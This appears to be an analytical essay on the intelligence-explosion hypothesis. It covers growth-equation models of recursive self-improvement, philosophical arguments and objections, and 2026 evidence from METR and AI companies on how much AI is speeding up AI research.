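METR itself is cautious. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

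If benchmarks only rank models, as Lewis argues, no trend in them can show that general capability is accelerating. People can still ask whether growth in a particular index or in the time horizon is accelerating, as long as they don't treat that measure as intelligence without saying so.

Researchers can't distinguish a single change of slope from continuing acceleration using only two growth rates, one before a break and one after. They need at least three non-overlapping periods, with dates chosen before they see the results, and the same tasks and rule for including models throughout. If doubling times went from 200 days to 100 and stayed there, the slope changed once. If they went from 200 to 100 to 50, growth was accelerating even on a logarithmic scale, though a finite-time singularity would require the pattern to continue.

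Such a test needs time as well as good data. Suppose the horizon starts at five hours and the next doubling takes 90 days. In one scenario every later doubling also takes 90 days. In the other, each takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into 900 days. After one year the horizons would be about 83 and 150 hours. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of more than four, which is too wide to distinguish the two scenarios. After two years the horizons would differ by a factor of about 200, which would be obvious if the measurements were still reliable. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind the January figures, and both scenarios pass 16 hours within the first six months.

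## Intelligence explosion as an argument and as a growth equation

People who expect an intelligence explosion think a feedback loop will accelerate AI progress, as intelligent systems design more intelligent successors. A trend in AI can also steepen for other reasons, such as bigger budgets. Good made the argument for the feedback loop in a few sentences. Chalmers later set out its premises, and other researchers have turned it into equations, which make it easier to see how many conditions must hold for an explosion to occur.

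### Good's argument and the gap in it

Good held that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could. Chalmers explains why it could also design a machine better than itself. If people designed the first machine, it can't be better than the best machine people can design. The first machine can design one better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

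The first round is almost a matter of logic, as long as a better machine is physically possible. The later rounds depend on how large the gains are. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine designs a more intelligent one, as Good expected, and the series never ends. But no machine gets more than about 21% above the starting point, so the machines never leave human intelligence far behind. Good's argument therefore needs a further premise about the size of the gains.

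### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++.

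Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers sets this aside by judging intelligence only by behaviour, since machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

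The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible. Brain simulation may not be either, because a more accurate simulation wouldn't be more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning probably is, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers build today's leading AI systems with machine learning, which supports the premise, though a method that has been easy to improve so far could still become hard to improve near the human level.

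The third premise contains Good's feedback loop. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and AI++ means 100 times the human level, 49 generations are enough to reach it. The thesis therefore only has to hold for 49 generations of one kind of system.

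| Step in the argument | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| People will build AI. | Empirical |
| They will use an extendible method, or one that soon leads to an extendible method. | Empirical |
| Extending the method produces AI+. | True by the definition of "extendible" |
| More intelligent systems can design proportionately more intelligent successors. | Empirical, and the main point of dispute |
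| Enough gains of this kind add up to AI++. | Mathematical, if every gain is the same percentage and AI++ is a fixed multiple of the human level |
| The later steps take only decades. | Empirical; Chalmers expects machines to run on much faster hardware than brains |
| Nothing stops the designers from using their abilities. | A condition on the whole argument |

Chalmers concedes that the argument works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others, such as logarithmic versions of the scales where it works. He restricts it to scales that fit people's intuitions about intelligence, but this narrows the choice little because those intuitions give little guidance on how many times more intelligent one system is than another.

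He also offers a version that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires one ability, G, that amplifies itself, and another ability, H, that people care about and that rises whenever G rises far enough. G might be programming and H some kind of reasoning. This version is easier to test because researchers can measure programming without first agreeing on what intelligence is. But the link between G and H is then a separate empirical premise. If the link is weak, machines could become extremely good at programming but hardly any better at curing diseases.

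### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects only to the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level, which he argues is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

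How extraordinary the claim is depends on the version. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That 33-million-fold increase amounts to a doubling every two years, so exponential growth in technology can last for half a century. The claim that intelligence will grow like this, or faster, is much bolder, and some defenders don't make it. Muehlhauser and Salamon, for example, describe an explosion that has to be fairly rapid but needn't follow any particular growth law.

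Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

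He is probably right, but chips kept improving at the same pace throughout the 18-fold decline because companies put in far more research effort. An AI system that improves AI also enlarges the research workforce. The objection is therefore incomplete until someone uses the growth equations to compare how fast the work gets harder with how fast the workforce grows.

Two more of his objections concern limits. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Physical limits also eventually stop growth, and the transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms across. Chalmers had already answered the second objection by saying it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. The two positions are compatible, because physical limits guarantee that growth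 will end but don't determine whether machines will be far more intelligent than people by then.

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. Chess and Go are weak examples because Elo ratings make exponential gains in strength look linear, but the other three don't depend on Elo. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared a year later, has grown exponentially, but few people would accept it as a measure of intelligence, so his challenge remains unmet.

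Thorstad also examines Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is mainly one example. Chalmers says that Alan Turing's design ability differed only a little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single moment from the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

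Chalmers could answer the second point by making design ability itself the self-amplifying capacity. That doesn't help with the example, since Turing's machines couldn't design anything. The thesis needs to hold for only about 49 generations, but one observation is very little evidence for that many. Thorstad has shown that the thesis lacks support, but hasn't shown that it is false.

### Bostrom's formula and the history of chips

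In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the rate at which intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as larger databases, better hardware and the possibility of a single decisive insight. Thorstad replies that the first two are plausible but would hardly be enough to produce superintelligence, and that the third merely restates the hope that recalcitrance will be low.

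Bostrom also argues from history. If roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, recalcitrance must have fallen in proportion to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence, because the same effort added more and more capacity. Once the AI does the work, effort grows in proportion to I. Dividing effort by recalcitrance then gives a growth rate proportional to I². According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

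Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant and that chips aren't intelligence. The first objection weakens the argument less than he thinks. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold, or by about four doublings. But each doubling also added twice as many transistors as the one before, so the effort per transistor fell sharply. If these figures replace Bostrom's constant effort, growth is proportional to about I^1.8 instead of I², and there is still a finite-time singularity. The second objection is more serious, because a history of transistor counts can't show how recalcitrance changes for intelligence unless intelligence rises in proportion to those counts, and hardly anyone believes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

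### The growth equation

The simplest equation for the feedback loop makes the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is some measure of the AI system, k scales the growth rate, and p is the feedback exponent. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and A follows a steepening curve like the one in Kremer's population model.

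Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year, which makes A double every year when p is 1.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 16 | 57 |
| 6 | 21 | 64 | about 7,400 |
| About 7.2 | 32 | about 148 | past every finite level |

When p is above 1, the singularity occurs after 1/((p − 1)k) years, which here is 1/(0.2 × 0.693), or about 7.2 years. After one year, the values of the three processes are still within about 10% of each other.

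To say where p comes from, researchers usually borrow a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A stands for technology, L for the number of researchers and δ for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β expresses Thorstad's objection mathematically. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth rate from a fixed number of researchers falls by 24% every time technology doubles. With a constant number of researchers, the model can't produce even exponential growth.

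The result changes if the researchers are AI systems and A measures how efficiently their software uses computing power. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. With C for the amount of computing power:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation, and keeping C fixed, gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the simple equation again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, p is 1.2. Each doubling of A adds researchers, which makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, but it also makes further progress harder, which slows it by 24%. Together these effects raise the growth rate by about 15%. If the values of λ and β are swapped, p is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%. In the first case A diverges after about 7.2 years, while in the second it has reached only 32 by then.

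In this model, the returns to research, r, equal λ/β. Both r and p exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so r determines whether the model diverges. It doesn't determine the date, because the same r can go with different values of p. For example, r is 1.5 both when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4 and when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2. In the second case p is lower, at 1.1, and with the same k the singularity comes after about 14 years instead of seven.

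Authors use the letter r for both quantities. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the feedback exponent, which is p here, while much of the work on automated AI research uses it for λ/β. With β at 0.4, an r of 1.2 puts the singularity about 7 years away if r means p, and about 18 years away if it means λ/β.

Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in efficiency, and with it the number of AI researchers, rather than in intelligence, since none of the researchers has to become more intelligent. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That seems reasonable for speed, but the model doesn't reach Chalmers's AI++ without the kind of link that Chalmers required between G and H. The model also holds computing power fixed while assuming that more researchers always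 help, although they may have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

### Why the length of the loop matters

When A grows at a rate proportional to a power of A, any super-exponential growth has a finite-time singularity, meaning that A becomes infinite at a finite time. Ord shows that this is specific to powers. If the growth rate is instead proportional to A × log A, a slight variant of Moravec's equation, A grows as a double exponential, which is super-exponential but has no such singularity.

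Adding up the doubling times shows why. When growth is proportional to A^1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take 7.2 years in total. When growth is proportional to A × log A, the second doubling takes roughly 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

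A logarithm like this could arise if AI researchers learned from each other, so that each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of their number. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil similarly suggested that the internet's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users. But Ord considers this a narrow possibility, since almost any extra difficulty in research would cancel out the logarithm.

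His more important addition is to account for the time each round of improvement takes. The equations so far assume that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, someone has to train a new model, or build a factory for a new kind of chip, before the gains can feed into further research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions. For AI it ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for a better training process, to decades for a new way of making chips.

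Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If the system instead adds its gains once a year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It never becomes infinite, even with stronger feedback, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A loop therefore can't have a finite-time singularity if its generation time is fixed, or if its rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

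Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. A process that improves in rounds has a finite-time singularity if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before some date. He calls this the Zeno condition.
- A passes every finite level if the rounds continue. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

A process that fails one condition can't make up for it by doing well on the other. Ord gives two examples, described here with a first round that takes a year. In one, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on of a year, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, to 8, to 2,048 and then to a number with 620 digits, all in a little over two years. This process has no finite-time singularity, because the lengths of the rounds don't add up to a finite total. In the other, the nth round takes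 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. This process reaches a finite-time singularity after about a century, but in the first fifty years it adds less than 70 to A.

Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic the process would be for people living through it.

### Solomonoff's model with a floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff built one of the first models of this kind. He assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years with a human research community of constant size, and faster as AI systems enlarged that community. If each year's budget buys, at the initial price, as much AI capacity as the whole human community has, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years.

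Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years of his middle case.

Ord uses a simplified version with the same doublings as Yudkowsky's example: two years, then one, then half a year, with infinity after four. But a new generation of chips can't take arbitrarily little time to develop and manufacture. Suppose that no round can take less than three months:

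| Years | A doubling every 2 years | Solomonoff's loop with a three-month floor | Solomonoff's loop without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | past every finite level |
| 5 | 5.7 | 512 | – |
| 6 | 8 | 8,192 | – |

With the floor, there is no singularity. From 3.75 years onwards, speed doubles every three months, so growth is exponential but no longer super-exponential. Speed still increases 16-fold every year, which most people would call an explosion.

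Ord finds a path of this general shape quite plausible for AI. Progress is exponential while people do the research, and its growth rate then rises as automation shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until A approaches a ceiling. This assumes that each round improves A by a constant percentage; if each round only added a constant amount, growth would end up linear. The ceiling might come from the best possible algorithm of a given type, or from a shortage of training data about some subjects, and it could be far below the limits of intelligence.

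### What measurements can show

The last two columns of the table are identical for 3.75 years. Someone who measured computing speed perfectly during that time couldn't tell whether it was heading for infinity or for steady exponential growth.

The same problem affects p, because any measurement covers only a limited range of A, and a singularity also depends on how A grows beyond that range. Suppose researchers measure an exponent of 1.2 while A rises from 1 to 32, which takes about 3.6 years in the earlier example. If the exponent then drops to 0.8 for good, there is no singularity. Now suppose they measure 0.8 over the same range, which takes 7.2 years, and the exponent then rises to 1.2 for good. A's percentage growth rate falls throughout the measured period, but A diverges about 14 years later.

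Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Even a steadily rising growth rate doesn't imply a singularity. If a measure A grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, then A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

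His conclusion applies to both sides of the dispute about the proportionality thesis. Thorstad is right that Turing's success is evidence about a single point on the curve. But falling productivity in research on drugs, crops and chips is evidence about only a limited stretch of it, and people did nearly all of that research. Thorstad could fairly reply that he is only arguing that the thesis lacks support, and that several long declines are better evidence than one anecdote.

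Researchers who assume that A grows at a rate of kA^p can estimate p and so test whether that model diverges. The result depends heavily on the assumed equation, though, and the test would need very precise measurements. After one year, exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 give values of 1.9 and 2.1 for A, and no current measure of AI progress is precise enough to separate them reliably.

Without the assumption, an exponent above 1 over some range is still evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 is evidence against it. It also helps to know whether the exponent has been rising or falling. Measurements of generation time may be even more useful. If no round takes less than three months and no round more than doubles A, A can't grow more than 16-fold in a year, whatever the growth equation. Ord suggests policymakers could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially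 for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

Claims about a finite period are also much easier to test than claims about infinity. One example is "AI software will become 100 times more efficient within three years of the date when AI systems do all the research." Given a measure of efficiency and a rule for deciding when people have stopped contributing, this claim can be shown false, whatever happens to the curve afterwards. Such claims are also closer to what most people who worry about an intelligence explosion have in mind.

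Some of the feared consequences of an intelligence explosion don't require one. Suppose automation makes AI progress follow the same path it would with only human researchers, but ten times as fast. The shape of the curve stays the same. If A used to double every two years, it now doubles about every ten weeks, and growth is still exponential. But governments and safety researchers get about five weeks to deal with changes that would have taken a year. A company three months behind the leader is behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress, so the leader may be able to dominate its rivals. Even in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck, where a tenth of the process can't speed up at all, the whole process could still run almost ten times as fast.

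## Evidence on whether AI research speeds itself up

In 2026, AI companies and outside researchers published a growing number of figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. People often cite these figures as evidence for three claims at once: that AI systems do much of the work, that research goes faster as a result, and that the speed-up compounds, meaning that progress keeps accelerating even if a company adds no people or computers. An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to compound, which doesn't follow from the other two claims. AI could write all of a company's code and barely speed up research if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Research could also become twice as fast and then stay at that pace for years.

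### How much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. Outsiders could check the figure by rating a random sample of projects. If they found that people had made the important decisions in most of the projects credited to Claude, the true share would be much lower.

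Even an accurate share wouldn't be enough to calculate how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and they had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. Naam argues from OpenAI's data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a system can be useful on long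 tasks without replacing the people who help it.

AI systems are much better at some parts of research than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites company tests in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

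### Trials and self-reports

The most reliable way to test whether AI speeds up a task is to randomize whether people may use it. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

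The trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. It provides little evidence about AI research in late 2026, because the tools were much weaker then and the developers were maintaining large, mature programs.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal because developers increasingly held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial recalls doing the same with important or daunting tasks, as well as large open-ended ones, on which AI might have helped him more.

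In a note on the new data, METR (2026) concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some from taking part. METR adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on each task is no longer a good measure of their output. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and trials like these will become harder to run.

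Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately, because people who use AI may spend time on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR (2026) calculates that each researcher therefore gets more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula implies that their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code for the same result, and only Anthropic has the data to check this.

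METR has also criticised the use of self-reports as reassurance. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the level of risk. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

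### Anthropic's twofold threshold

METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company as a whole was progressing roughly twice as fast as before. According to Infobae, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause this, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant.

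*Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. METR's finding doesn't fully answer these critics, because it concerns computing power for training, and companies also need a great deal for experiments. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't judge how well METR separated the two.

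The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, with good reason given the results of its trial with developers.

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" at a sustained doubling of the pace. In September 2026 the company reported that it had not met the threshold. A few days before METR published its report in November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the definition. thezvi quotes Cotra's view that, judging by METR's report, Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

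METR's figures can't settle this. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of that threshold, and NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redactions were necessary to avoid handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster", and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

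The estimates had been rising quickly. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher partly because it included unreleased models. AI research at Anthropic has therefore probably sped up, and AI is probably a major cause. This conclusion would be much weaker if companies that use little AI in their research had sped up just as much, or if progress returned to its old pace while Anthropic's use of AI kept rising.

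### Returns to research

Whether the speed-up compounds depends partly on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits progress, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Falling research productivity doesn't show that r is below 1. Thorstad's figure of an 18-fold fall for computer chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Transistor counts doubled about five times as often as research effort over that period, so r for chips was roughly 5. Research productivity also fell across the American economy as a whole, but there the paper's estimates imply an r of only about a third.

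*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, gives estimates for several kinds of software. The estimate is about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, and about 1.4 for computer vision, though that figure is much less certain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes this evidence as imperfect and mixed.

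In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used such estimates to argue that r for AI software may well exceed 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range reflects their judgement as well as data, and it includes values at which software progress would accelerate and values at which it would soon slow down.

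Cunningham and colleagues estimate r more directly. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. They assume that both have roughly tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1, the boundary value. But published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

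This range is wide partly because nobody observes efficiency directly. Researchers usually infer it from the improvement in AI models that growth in computing power doesn't explain. Data on research input are also poor, because companies publish few figures on how many of their employees do research or how much computing power their experiments use.

Past gains in efficiency may also have depended on ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found faster progress for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping a company until it also had more computing power for training. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were looking for them, and might have found others if computing power had stopped growing.

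An r below 1 for software wouldn't rule out acceleration if other feedback loops helped. Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek (2026) model a network in which improvements in one field speed up research in others. Suppose 1% better software speeds up improvements in software by 0.6% and in hardware by 0.5%, and 1% better hardware speeds up improvements in hardware by 0.6% and in software by 0.5%. Neither field's own loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration, but adding the effects between the fields raises the combined strength to 1.1, which is enough. But Cunningham and colleagues expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the loop within software.

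### Can AI researchers manage with the same computers?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra researchers may add little if computing power doesn't keep up. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. The table shows how much research effort grows if AI multiplies research labour while computing power for experiments stays fixed, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

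| Increase in research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that software could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, a condition they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending, so a share of one-third would require an r above 3.

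One study estimated σ, a measure of how easily labour and computing power can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of spending fell. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that the two can easily replace each other.

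But perhaps researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models. These models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The same fall in labour's share of spending then suggests that labour and experiments can't replace each other. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more labour adds nothing without more experiments.

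The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power, a 1 to 3 ratio of research to training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10%. The two figures may define training differently, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates of σ, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant.

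Later work hasn't resolved the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves this bottleneck out of its model and notes that it could prevent an explosion. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would face a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this conclusion.

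Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies should randomly vary how much labour and computing power each research team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If adding AI researchers kept raising a team's output while its computing power stayed fixed, the case that computing power is a bottleneck would be much weaker.

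A partial bottleneck could also explain why Anthropic's employees report a 12-fold gain when the company is progressing only about twice as fast. If σ is 1 and labour accounts for a third of research effort, 12 times as much labour raises research effort about 2.3 times. Both figures could therefore be right, though the employees may still be exaggerating.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into a test of whether acceleration can sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

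strength of the loop = r × (increase in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of growth in efficiency)

The index is Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points when efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). With r at 1, the strength therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. The index's units cancel out, so its arbitrary scale matters less here than when people use it to measure intelligence.

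To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

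The conclusion depends heavily on r. The table applies the formula to published estimates of efficiency growth, assuming that research input triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r | Approximate gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 | Over 40% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
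| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research input may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input is growing faster than before but efficiency isn't, r is lower and the condition is harder to meet.

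The gain of 9% may also be too high because it equates engineers' productivity with total research effort, which depends on computing power as well. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort and σ is 1, a fourfold gain for engineers raises total effort by only about 3% per point. The loop would then need to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. Naam similarly concludes that it would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong.

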